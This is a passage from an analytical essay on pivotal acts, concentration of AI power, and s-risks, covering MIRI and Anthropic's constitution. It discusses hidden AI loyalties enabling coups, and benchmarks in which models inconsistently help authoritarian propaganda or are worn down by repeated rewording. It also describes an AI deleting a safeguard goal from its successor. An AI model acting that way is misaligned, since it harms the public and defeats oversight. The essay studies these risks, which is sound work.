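Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct. It would also have less need to sell its best systems, which would leave the rest of the world relatively weaker. Since there is only one president, it would work more closely with the government, and the project and the government would be less able to check each other. All of this would make a coup easier, as would a hidden loyalty, which would be harder to discover with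 fewer independent experts.

Whether merging AI projects is a good idea depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose that a merger would cut this risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of extinction starts at 10%, the merger removes two points of extinction risk and adds three of dictatorship risk, so it is a bad idea. If it starts at 90%, as MIRI believes, the merger removes 18 points and is clearly worth doing. Having more projects also creates more chances for one of them to release something lethal, which matters most to people who expect the typical project to fail at alignment.

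Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, they suggest limiting a single project to carrying out the most expensive stage of training and testing the results for safety. It would have to share nearly state-of-the-art models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. If there are several projects, a rule could limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell its competitors any model that took a tenth as much effective computing power to train as its best one.

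These rules, like the promises of temporary control in other plans, might not hold once a central project had huge amounts of power. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances at that point, and say they have seen no proposal that comes close to answering this. Separate companies have to compete to survive, but a central project would share its technology only because a policy required it to.

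Several countries could instead run a project together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the advantages and drawbacks of this and sketches a preferred version. A joint project could avoid giving one president sole command, but the member governments would still have to prevent any one of them from taking it over, and do so before the system could resist them.

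### Safeguards inside the developer

Yudkowsky's criteria for an adequate AGI project include trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. These would help against incompetence, since leaders who understand the danger are more likely to stop in time. They offer much less protection against an ambitious leader, who could manipulate the person judging whether the command is trustworthy if that person belongs to the project. Keeping research private does not fully work either, because researchers can quit and take what they know to a competitor.

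OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that the company will avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Employees and journalists can cite this promise when they object to the company's actions. But OpenAI's own leaders would decide what counts as "unduly", and if they believed that only their lead in AI could prevent human extinction, they would probably not consider the power it gave them undue.

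Anthropic has tried to put a similar safeguard into the model itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it intends its Claude models to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary from the *California Law Review*, singles out a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

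The proposal is, in effect, for AI to replace the check that human soldiers and officials used to provide. If this worked, it would also rule out most pivotal acts. Suppose Anthropic decided it had to disable every other developer's computers to prevent extinction. A Claude that followed its constitution should probably refuse, since the company would be seizing power over the whole industry without legal authority. Anthropic could train an exception for real emergencies, but then everyone else would have to trust Anthropic to judge what counts as one.

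Anthropic could also rewrite Claude's constitution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early to make the document hard to amend, because Anthropic will discover mistakes in it. But he points out that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. A few executives who wanted an obedient Claude might therefore only need to change the text and train a new version. But a model that nobody could retrain would be dangerous if its idea of legitimacy was wrong. Anyone who can retrain an AI to correct its mistakes can also remove its scruples, so outside oversight of training matters at least as much as the wording of the rules.

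*PowerBench* (2026) measures how much a model helps a user who is trying to shift power, and whether this depends on the user's nationality, the language of the request, whom the request would affect, and whether the user is a person or another AI. These comparisons matter because a model that refuses one country's generals but helps another's is taking sides. An experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, which *PowerBench* cites, suggests this could happen. Eight models, including those from American companies, favoured democratic values and leaders but became more favourable towards authoritarian figures when the researchers wrote to them in Mandarin.

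The evidence about propaganda is clearer. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested whether models would help authoritarian states influence public opinion in other countries. It drew on more than 2,100 real information operations and tried four ways of framing the request on 17 models from eight providers. Most models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others complied but toned it down. Propaganda is very different from a coup, and a model might be more careful with a request to help arrest members of parliament. Still, the models refused inconsistently, even though developers have an obvious reason to want consistent refusals in this area.

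Occasional compliance with illegitimate orders is a bigger problem in an AI than in an army. If a model refuses such an order 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who can reword the order and ask 50 times has a 92% chance of getting the model to comply at least once. A general who gave the same order to 50 officers might also find one who agreed, but the other 49 would then know what he was planning.

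## Extinction and extreme suffering as measures of such plans

If some futures are worse than extinction, making human extinction less likely is not enough reason to support a pivotal act, because the act could save people's lives but leave them in one of those futures.

### What counts as an s-risk

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large compared with the future suffering that people can expect to influence. Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) instead makes the comparison with past suffering, defining an s-risk as an event that would cause an astronomical amount of suffering, "vastly exceeding" all suffering on Earth so far.

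Most dystopias would fall far short of this. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. A world dictatorship that kept eight billion people at a time miserable throughout their 80-year lives would take about 1,000 years to affect that many people. If "vastly exceeding" means at least a hundredfold, it would take about 100,000 years.

A regime could reach that point much sooner by creating more minds. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of them were in agony, that would be ten trillion minds, about 100 times the number of people who have ever lived. This is why writing about s-risks is so often about space settlement and digital minds.

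An s-risk can also occur in a future that is mostly wonderful. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. At that ratio, today's Earth would have less than one unhappy person. They count the event as an s-risk but not an existential risk, because humanity still achieves nearly all it could. Rozas (2023), reviewing Baumann's later book in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, finds it problematic to define s-risks by total suffering. I share some of this doubt, because a large enough population will contain an enormous amount of suffering even if almost everyone in it thrives.

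The table applies Baumann's definition and the usual definition of an existential catastrophe to six outcomes. Baumann gives versions of four of them, and I added the two dictatorships.

| Outcome | S-risk? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and the universe stays empty | No | Yes |
| A dictatorship keeps people on Earth permanently, in dull but bearable lives | No | Yes |
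| An uncontrolled AI fills space with suffering minds | Yes | Yes |
| A flourishing civilisation runs vast numbers of programs that suffer | Yes | No |
| A brutal dictatorship lasts forty years and falls | No | No |
| People settle space and almost nobody suffers | No | No |

The fourth row is open to dispute because, as Baumann points out, "potential" can depend on one's values. Someone who thinks a cosmic future is worth having only if it contains no severe suffering would say that the flourishing civilisation has also lost its potential. On that view, every s-risk is an existential risk.

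An s-risk need not be worse than extinction, so Sotala and Gloor grade the outcomes. In the mildest, a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all past suffering. In the next, there is a period when more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In the worst, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all the people who will ever live. Under many ethical views, either of the first two might be acceptable if it led to a much better future, but the third would be acceptable under hardly any.

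In a survey cited by Sotala and Gloor, most seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death, though some people doubt that any life could be worse than no life. The patients were mostly imagining these conditions, and people often adapt to illness better than they expect. But where the law allows euthanasia, some people choose it after experiencing the condition.

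### Routes from a bid for control to extreme suffering

Baumann (2017) separates incidental s-risks, in which suffering is a by-product of something else, from agential s-risks, in which somebody wants to cause harm. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds natural s-risks, which happen without anyone's involvement. A bid for control could lead to incidental or agential s-risks.

Cruel rulers are the obvious danger. Until now, death has limited how long anyone could be tortured, but Sotala and Gloor suggest that advanced technology could heal slaves so that their owners could hurt them again, or keep criminals alive indefinitely to punish them. Punishing criminals this way would not require many sadists, since plenty of people today think that criminals deserve to suffer severely.

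A group that won control but had scruples about ruling anybody could cause the same harm. Suppose it told its AI to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee that some owners used their territory for widespread cruelty. With eight billion owners, even one sadist in a million would mean 8,000 territories run by sadists. Anyone who ends a dangerous period by handing out power therefore has to keep some laws in force.

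Indifference may be more dangerous than cruelty because it is much more common. Baumann gives the example of factory farming. Hardly anyone wants animals to suffer, but people want cheap meat, and the cheapest way to produce it happens to involve suffering. Humans slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

Digital minds could end up in a similar position. Pain probably evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that needed billions of worker robots or smaller programs might therefore build them to feel pain, if that made them work better. Researchers call such programs suffering subroutines. Sotala and Gloor add that the workers might have little happiness to offset the pain. On one psychological theory, fear and disgust trigger specific useful responses, while joy encourages play and exploration, which build skills and friendships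 over time. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed for their jobs would have little reason to make them feel joy.

Nobody knows whether such programs could feel anything. An AI might rarely create suffering by accident if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, but it might do so constantly if quite simple algorithms can suffer. Baumann notes that people have no reliable test for sentience in systems very unlike a human brain.

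Alignment would not remove this danger. An AI that served people who cared only about humans would have no reason to spare its subroutines from suffering. Even an AI designed to maximise happiness might use suffering subroutines to save time. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took this estimate literally might use suffering robots that are ready now rather than spend another year designing contented ones.

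A superintelligence might also create conscious simulations of people to study them, then mistreat or delete them, which Bostrom calls mindcrime. Baumann mentions that such simulations could be used to predict what people would do in a conflict, and a group planning to disable other countries' computers would very much want those predictions. This is another reason to prefer, as Yudkowsky does, an AI that thinks only about engineering, because it would have less need to simulate presidents and generals.

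Conflict between powerful AIs could be worse still, since they might cause suffering deliberately. Suppose one AI cares about suffering and its rival does not. The rival could create a million minds and threaten to torture them unless it gets what it wants. If the first AI refuses, the rival might carry out the threat so that others take its next one seriously. Althaus and Gloor call this an extortion tactic, and it works only against those who care about suffering. A pivotal act that succeeded completely would leave nobody to make such threats. But if it destroyed most rival projects and missed a well-hidden one, two powerful AIs could end up fighting for control of the future, each with strong reason to use any leverage it had.

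### Near misses

An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to create creatures like people. An AI almost aligned with human values would have a reason to create them. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls this second case a near miss and warns that some near misses could produce far more suffering than an AI that had learned nothing about human values.

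In Tomasik's simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of what humanity values and is meant to maximise those values, but a sign error makes it minimise them. The result would be the worst future that the description allows. Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, since programmers could protect against it with sanity checks and independent copies. But small errors do sometimes reverse the meaning of an instruction. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn that an email to its chairman, John Podesta, was "illegitimate", but typed "legitimate". Hackers got into the account, which would not have happened if the aide had typed gibberish.

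Tomasik's other example is less extreme and perhaps more plausible. People ask an AI to fill space with happy minds, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it makes minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because this suffering is accidental, each mind would suffer much less than in a future designed for torment, but there could be an astronomical number of minds.

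An AI could also learn human values accurately but give some of them the wrong weight. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that gave such opinions too much weight could leave people in pain for the sake of propriety.

If near misses were the only danger, some alignment research could be worse than none. The risk of a near miss would peak somewhere between no research, which would produce something like the paperclip AI that doesn't aim at human values at all, and perfect research, which would produce a fully aligned AI. Tomasik doesn't know which side of the peak humanity is on. But a developer who rushed into a pivotal act because a rival was three weeks from finishing would presumably stop its alignment work somewhere in the middle, and would know less than usual about what it had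 built.

Tomasik does not claim that near misses are the worst danger overall. The AI that makes depressed minds might still avoid torturing people, whereas the paperclip AI would simulate torture if that helped it make paperclips. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience so badly that it created hardly any minds. He worries mostly about the few designs that come close to reversing the sign of the intended values, because their results could be so terrible that they matter even if they are very unlikely.

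### Keeping an AI's design away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky calls a fate worse than death a hyperexistential risk, meaning an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he proposes choosing an AI design in which no simple error could produce such an outcome.

Let *V* stand for everything that people value. An AI that maximises *V* is very close to one that maximises −*V*, since they differ by a single sign. It is also a tempting target for extortion, because it has worked out which outcome is worst according to *V* and can reveal which threat would work best against it.

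The developers could try to add a decoy by giving the AI the goal *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* makes some harmless event count as the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number written on it. If the sign of *U* flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI would threaten to print the number. But a clever AI would notice that people would only print the number because *W* makes it matter to the AI. By the AI's own standards, deleting *W* would then be an excellent way to prevent the event, so it would probably leave *W* out of any successor it built. Choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway might avoid this, but the developers would have to make the AI care about the event enough for the decoy to work, but not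 so much that it neglected everything else.

Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI a full description of human values. A task-directed AGI could avoid all large effects on the world except those its operators had approved. It could learn from examples in which people labeled both death and fates worse than death "bad". Reversing its goals might still kill everyone, but the AI would lack the information needed to find anything worse.

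He thinks designers can keep an AI far from goals that would lead it to torment people, because only a few unusual goals do so, while most would lead it merely to kill them. He does not think developers can keep an AI far from causing extinction in the same way. Any system powerful enough for a pivotal act is close to one that would destroy the world if somebody removed its limits, so developers can only try to prevent the errors that would lead there. He compares this to a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34, which is a small step from one that gives −34. Engineers simply have to prevent that error.

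This is a further argument against giving a first AGI the goal of coherent extrapolated volition, since an AI that learns everything people want also learns everything they dread. The principle has drawbacks, however. One reader of the Arbital page objected that an AI which sees no difference between death and a fate worse than death would have no preference if it had to choose between them, and would refuse to let a person in hopeless agony die. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people like without learning what they dislike, because to find out whether somebody values being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain.

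Separation also does not prevent misuse by the operators, who know what people dread and whose orders a task-directed AGI accepts. It protects against accidents and makes the AI harder to blackmail, but a cruel ruler could give the AI the missing information himself.

### How a single power could prevent suffering

Taking control could cause s-risks, but Sotala and Gloor argue that it could also prevent them. A superintelligence that established itself as a singleton could prevent almost any outcome, including private torture and the wars of extortion described above, though whether it did so would depend on its values.

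Sotala and Gloor also think that a world without any central power could drift into extreme suffering even if nobody wanted it. Bostrom imagines an economy of uploaded human minds that work constantly. If anxious or unhappy minds were more productive, employers who made their workers happy would go out of business. Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on whether happiness and productivity happen to go together. Similarly, nearly everyone might prefer a world where every country halved its army and spent the money on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first. A ruler who could enforce rules on everyone could solve this kind of problem.

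Another page, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, similarly suggests that global governance would probably be the best way to strengthen international cooperation in the long run, since national governments reduce violence among their citizens. This comparison supports having a common authority but offers little guidance on how to create one, a question over which many countries have fought civil wars.

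People may also care more than the history of factory farming suggests. Sotala and Gloor quote the view that they are "not evil, just lazy". If meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from farms, people could abandon factory farming out of the same laziness that led them to create it. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. On this view, technology might remove much of the suffering that a benevolent ruler would otherwise have to forbid.

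Carl Shulman, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, gives a reason to expect more happiness than suffering in a future with many independent groups. Suppose that some groups used part of their resources to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and others did the same for suffering. Many more people want pleasure than suffering, so even a weak preference for kindness would lead to more pleasure overall. Sotala and Gloor note that an uncaring singleton could prevent anyone from producing that pleasure. Even if there were more happiness than suffering overall, the possibility that some groups would deliberately create suffering would still increase the danger of an astronomical amount of it.

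A single power would therefore tend to make the outcome more extreme. A compassionate ruler could protect every mind within its reach, including those that a divided world would neglect, but if the ruler were indifferent, no other group could protect them. I think the case for using control to prevent suffering is good if one can choose the ruler, and much weaker if the ruler is whoever happens to win a race for control.

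### A comparison with invented numbers

A pivotal act could reduce one kind of risk while increasing another. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, gives this as one reason to consider extinction and astronomical suffering together. The following probabilities are made up to show what difference considering them together makes.

| | Extinction | Good future | Terrible future |
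|---|---|---|---|
| Without the act | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| With the act | 30% | 58% | 12% |

The act cuts the risk of extinction from 50% to 30% but more than doubles the probability of a terrible future, so whether someone should support it depends on which of the two they look at. Counting both as existential catastrophes favours the act, since their combined probability falls from 55% to 42%. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, so it would recommend the act, but it treats all such catastrophes as equally bad. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against using this rule alone, partly because the rule suits a world in which the likely futures fall into two groups by value.

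We can distinguish extinction from something worse by giving extinction a value of 0, a good future +1, and a terrible future −*k*. The expected value is then 0.45 − 0.05*k* without the act and 0.58 − 0.12*k* with it. The act is better if 0.13 is greater than 0.07*k*, so *k* must be below about 1.9.

If a terrible future is as bad as a good one is good, *k* is 1 and the act scores 0.46, against 0.40 without it. If a terrible future is three times as bad, the act scores 0.22, against 0.30 without it. The act lowers the probability of extinction by 20 percentage points, raising the probability of the good future by 13 points and of the terrible one by 7. It therefore scores higher only if *k* is below about 1.9, which is 13 divided by 7.

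Whether to support the act also depends on the risk of extinction without it. Suppose a pessimist accepts the same estimates of what would happen with the act, but thinks that without it there is a 90% chance of extinction, a 9% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of a terrible one. The pessimist should support the act for any *k* below about 4.5. An optimist who also accepts those estimates, but thinks that without the act the chances are 10% for extinction, 85% for a good future and 5% for a terrible one, should oppose it even if *k* is 0, because on these numbers the act makes extinction more likely.

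"Terrible future" is also a very broad category, so anyone who says that a pivotal act would risk "dystopia" needs to specify which kind. Suppose that nearly all of the extra 7 percentage points are dictatorships about as bad as extinction, with a value of 0, and only 0.1 percentage points are astronomical suffering. The act is then better unless that suffering is more than 130 times as bad as a good future is good. If lives in the dictatorships were somewhat worth living, the case for the act would be stronger.

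### How ethical views set *k*

Choosing *k* requires both a moral judgement about how bad suffering is and a prediction of how much there would be. Baumann describes a similar framework by Althaus, which multiplies the rate at which someone would trade suffering against happiness by the ratio of suffering to happiness they expect. Suppose someone thinks a unit of suffering is three times as bad as a unit of happiness is good. If the terrible future contained half as much suffering as the good one contained happiness, *k* would be 1.5 and they should support the act. If the amounts were equal, *k* would be 3 and they should oppose it.

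Classical utilitarians consider suffering as bad as equally intense happiness is good, so for them *k* is 1 if the good and terrible futures match in size and intensity. They would accept the act in the main example, but would reject it if they expected the terrible future to be much larger than the good one, or its suffering to be much more intense than the good one's happiness.

Suffering-focused views give higher values of *k*, for different reasons. Sotala and Gloor describe prioritarians, who think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. A prioritarian might choose a *k* of 5 or 50. Other people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. For them *k* has no upper limit, and they should oppose the act however much it reduces the risk of extinction. Some Buddhists and followers of Epicurus equate happiness with the absence of suffering. On that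 view, an empty universe lacks nothing, so a good future is worth at most 0 and the act's only benefit is sparing people the process of dying.

Views that give future people less weight are harder to classify, because the lower weight could apply to happy and unhappy people alike or only to happy ones. If only people alive today matter, extinction is terrible because it kills all of them, and a dictatorship should be judged by whether they would rather live under it than die. Most probably would, so *k* would be negative and the act would look very good, even if the dictatorship later created and tortured vast numbers of digital minds.

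Many people instead think that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people, but that it is still wrong to create someone who will suffer. This view gives little weight to the trillions of happy lives in a good future but full weight to trillions of miserable ones. Extinction is still bad for the eight billion people it would kill. But if the terrible future contains enough new minds in agony, their suffering outweighs those deaths, and the act looks very bad.

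Some views do not fit on this scale. Sotala and Gloor note that under theories based on rights, extreme suffering would be objectionable if it violated a right to good treatment or trapped somebody with no way out. Under such a theory, it might also matter whether the group itself caused the suffering, but *k* only measures how bad the suffering would be.

Two founders of an AI company could accept every probability in the table and still reach opposite conclusions about the act if one is a classical utilitarian and the other thinks nothing can ever outweigh torture.

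### Guesses, tiny probabilities and drastic acts

People have no good way of estimating these probabilities, and small changes in them greatly change the limit on *k*. If the act had an 8% chance of leading to a terrible future instead of 12%, and a good future were four percentage points more likely, the limit would rise from 1.9 to 5.7. If the chance of a terrible future were 20%, and a good future were eight points less likely, the limit would fall to 0.33. I doubt anyone can distinguish 8% from 20% in advance.

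Estimates of how good the future will be vary even more. Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists privately expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. They think this is much too high, because such a confident forecast would need enormous evidence and leaves little room for surprises. They also argue that s-risks can arise in many unrelated ways, so at least one may be fairly likely even if each is unlikely. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a total of about 10%. But the routes in this section are not very independent, since a ruler who cares about digital minds would prevent several of them at once. Someone could also inflate the total by thinking of more routes. Althaus and Gloor admit that similar accidents could produce happiness, such as subroutines that enjoy their work, though they expect accidental suffering to matter more.

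Another objection is that if *k* has no upper limit, it can outweigh everything else. Suppose somebody describes a future a billion times as bad as a good future is good. An act that raised its probability by one in 100 million would lose 10 units of expected value, far more than the 0.13 gained from extra good futures. People could then win any argument by imagining a worse future than anyone else had. Philosophers compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of eternal reward is supposed to outweigh any earthly sacrifice.

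Baumann agrees that most people find such reasoning dubious, but denies that concern about s-risks depends on it, because he thinks their probability isn't tiny. That is a fair reply if the act adds several percentage points of risk, as in the table, but it doesn't help someone whose estimate is one in 100 million. Reasoning from such a tiny probability shouldn't decide whether to carry out the act, because it works equally well for both sides. A defender can easily imagine an equally dreadful future that only the act would prevent.

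Finally, fear of s-risks could be used to justify drastic acts. In the main example, anyone whose *k* is above 9 gives the future without the act a negative expected value. Taken literally, this means they should prefer certain extinction to leaving things as they are. A group convinced that its rival's AI would torture people forever could excuse almost anything it did to stop that rival, including a pivotal act of its own.

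The economist James Miller has written a fictional version based only on the fear of extinction. In a passage from his book *Singularity Rising*, which he posted in the discussion of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an American president orders a strike on China with a thousand hydrogen bombs. His advisers think China's AI would have a 20% chance of wiping out humanity, and his spies cannot find the laboratory. He expects the war to kill more than a billion people, but considers it his duty because it would give his own team another decade to make its AI safe. He admits that he would have lied to the Chinese about the danger if that had helped America win. He could have justified the strike even more easily if he had feared a fate worse than extinction.

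Most people who work on s-risks reject this kind of conclusion. Baumann warns against unilateral attempts to stop technological progress, which he expects to cause fights with everyone who wants its benefits. He thinks slower progress could be part of a political compromise, however. Althaus and Gloor want people who worry about suffering to cooperate closely with those who worry about extinction. This is partly prudence, because a group that is sure about *k* may be wrong, and other people will resist the group whether or not it is right.

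People who disagree about *k* can still agree on measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other. Sotala and Gloor suggest preventing arms races and giving an AI a modest fallback goal to take over if its main goal fails a safety check. They warn against a fallback goal of only reducing suffering, since other AIs could then create suffering to blackmail an AI with that goal. If such safeguards cut the chance of a terrible future with a pivotal act from 12% to below 5%, without making extinction more likely, the act would be better than doing nothing at every positive value of *k*.

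## Public scrutiny and consent

Whoever carried out a pivotal act would be weighing the risk of extinction against the risk of tyranny on behalf of eight billion people, most of whom have probably never heard of the idea. The idea has had limited public scrutiny. Supporters have published much about it, but not some of the most important parts, and critics have argued with them at length on a few internet forums. Journalists and politicians have mostly discussed treaties and company safety instead, and the people affected have had no say.

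### What supporters published and what they kept private

MIRI was open about its general strategy. Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act has been free to read since 2015, and MIRI published its outline for a "minimal aligned AGI" while asking the public for donations. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it also told potential donors how its work fitted into the larger strategic picture.

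A year later, MIRI became much more secretive about its research. In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), Nate Soares announced that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research.

Soares worried that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors but doesn't make calculations faster, so publishing it could not have sped up computing. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although it isn't enough on its own to classify pictures of cats. MIRI could not tell which of the two its results would resemble. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely at retreats where everyone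 knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, and that most of their ideas were too confused to help outsiders anyway.

These are good reasons for keeping mathematics private, but they hardly apply to the question of who would command an AGI, since describing a board of directors doesn't help anyone develop a faster algorithm. Even so, Soares noted that MIRI no longer prioritized explaining its perspective. He was also more willing to share unfinished work with an AGI project that had "a commitment to the common good" and asked for it. MIRI itself would have judged whether a project qualified.

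Some writing about strategy came out late. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets out what Yudkowsky thought a trustworthy project would need. He wrote it in November 2017, four and a half years before it appeared. In the meantime, outsiders who wanted to judge MIRI's criteria had little more than a one-line list and a short explanation of two of its items. MIRI's staff had said that some of the topics were sensitive.

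Yudkowsky has never publicly named the pivotal act he would actually choose, and this is the biggest gap in public scrutiny. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has argued with him about strategy since 2004, says he knows what it is. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, wrote that it probably has problems similar to those of burning all GPUs. He gave no details because he couldn't remember why Yudkowsky was keeping it secret and so didn't know whether he was free to discuss it. Other people therefore can't check the plan or his criticism of it.

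Some supporters of pivotal acts have spoken only in private. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch wrote that he had heard the argument for forcibly shutting down rival projects from dozens of people, and that at least a dozen of them were not joking. They insisted that a company should use force because otherwise nobody would stop the other projects. Others told him that some AI company should "just melt all the chip fabs" once it had AGI, but backed down when he pressed them. He names none of these people, so nobody can check the count or find out where they worked. Where they worked matters more than how many there were, because one serious supporter in charge of an AGI would be more dangerous than a hundred with no control over one. Joking about the idea also makes it harder to criticise, because a supporter can always claim not to have meant it.

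Companies have disclosed even less about how they think about control. The public learned only years later, through a lawsuit, that OpenAI's founders had feared an "AGI dictatorship."

### Wei Dai's criticism and the replies

Some well-informed critics questioned the approach of Yudkowsky's institute, but very few people heard them. In 2004 Wei Dai suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying ways to make people more intelligent. He later proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and delaying AI until they had grown up. He recalls that Justin Shovelain independently circulated a document recommending that intelligence enhancement come first, and that most of the two dozen people who saw it agreed or nearly agreed. He doesn't know what happened to that proposal, and says that Yudkowsky never responded to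 many of Wei Dai's posts.

His 2025 post is about MIRI's plan as it stood around 2013, when the institute still hoped to create a sovereign AI with good values. MIRI abandoned the plan mainly because alignment proved so difficult. Wei Dai argues that people could have recognised it as a bad plan even if alignment had been easy, for five reasons:

- The builders would have relied on their own controversial theory of ethics.
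- A small team could not have found every hidden safety problem. If it was cautious it would never have switched the AI on, which would have made the project pointless, and if it did switch it on it would have been reckless.
- A small group would at some point have had the power to alter or destroy the world.
- Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this power if they had known about the plan, so the group would have had to violate widely held ethical constraints.
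- The plan encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and it drew attention away from people who wanted to stop AI development.

He supports the point about hidden problems with an example from cryptography. Researchers have published proofs that certain encryption methods are secure, and every expert in the field had reason to look for flaws in them. Some of these methods still turned out to be insecure years later, because the proofs had assumed something false about what an attacker could do. One participant answered that careful experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure. That is true, but they gain much of their confidence by letting strangers attack their work for years, and a secret project in a hurry could not do this.

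Another commenter, who called the reply about 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocate, said that listing a plan's defects proves little if every alternative is worse. Even an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would probably use untested ethics, overlook hidden dangers, put a few key staff in a position to seize power, and endanger people who never agreed to it. If it waited for everyone's consent, somebody else would finish first. The commenter also doubted that MIRI's plan to build an AI had sped up the race, because DeepMind's founder probably expected MIRI to fail. MIRI's warnings about superintelligence might have sped it up by making the technology seem important, but Wei Dai had recommended such warnings himself. On producing more geniuses, the commenter thought that existing ones had done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI.

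The commenter is right that the comparison has to be with real alternatives, but an international laboratory would have the same defects to a lesser degree. The governments paying for it could dismiss its director before the system was finished, while MIRI's supporters could only have stopped donating.

A researcher who thinks nobody should build AGI nevertheless told Wei Dai that concentrated power and public distrust would not necessarily rule out a pivotal act. If a team really had a solution, had checked it many times, and had worked out governance through "a sane and moral process", the researcher would probably want the team to go ahead. Wei Dai asked what this process was and whether anyone had written it down, and he doubted that any such process was compatible with speed and secrecy. The researcher's answer did not describe one, which seems to be the weakest point in the defence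 because the researcher's approval depended on it.

### Did MIRI want to take over the world?

Wei Dai's post originally described MIRI's plan as building a friendly AI "to take over the world" in order to reduce existential risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and their plan had always seemed to him to be working on alignment, building up a public research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising someone who was already going to build very powerful AI to use it for a pivotal act. None of the examples of pivotal acts on Arbital's page sounded to him like world conquest. He also uses the term for MIRI's proposed international ban.

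Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled discussions at the institute about acts such as melting all GPUs. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, her colleagues told her that the act had to be much bigger. She also pointed out Arbital's warning about the moral hazard facing a task-directed AGI's users, an acknowledgment that they would have a great deal of power. But she agreed that it was unclear to what extent MIRI intended to carry out such an act itself.

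A video uploaded in 2011 leaves little doubt that MIRI, in its early years, meant to build the AI itself. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quotes Yudkowsky explaining the reasoning behind the institute in that video as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." One participant believed that the aim changed in about 2016, from a sovereign AI to a limited one that would stabilise the world. There is less evidence about MIRI's plans after 2018, when most of its research was confidential, and Habryka could not confidently rule out that it was then planning to build such a system.

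Wei Dai eventually changed his wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI". The new wording is fairer, because "take over the world" suggests that ruling was the purpose, and nobody in the discussion gave evidence that it was. But the change does not weaken his objection to concentrated power, because operators who could stop every rival would have that power whatever they intended.

Habryka also gave MIRI credit for giving up on its confidential research. Years earlier, the researcher Carl Shulman had predicted that a careful small team would be able to abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe, and in Habryka's view MIRI did so. The decision shows that MIRI could admit failure, but it is weaker evidence of what MIRI would have done if the research had succeeded, because a working AI that could change the world would be much harder to give up.

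### Attention from journalists and politicians

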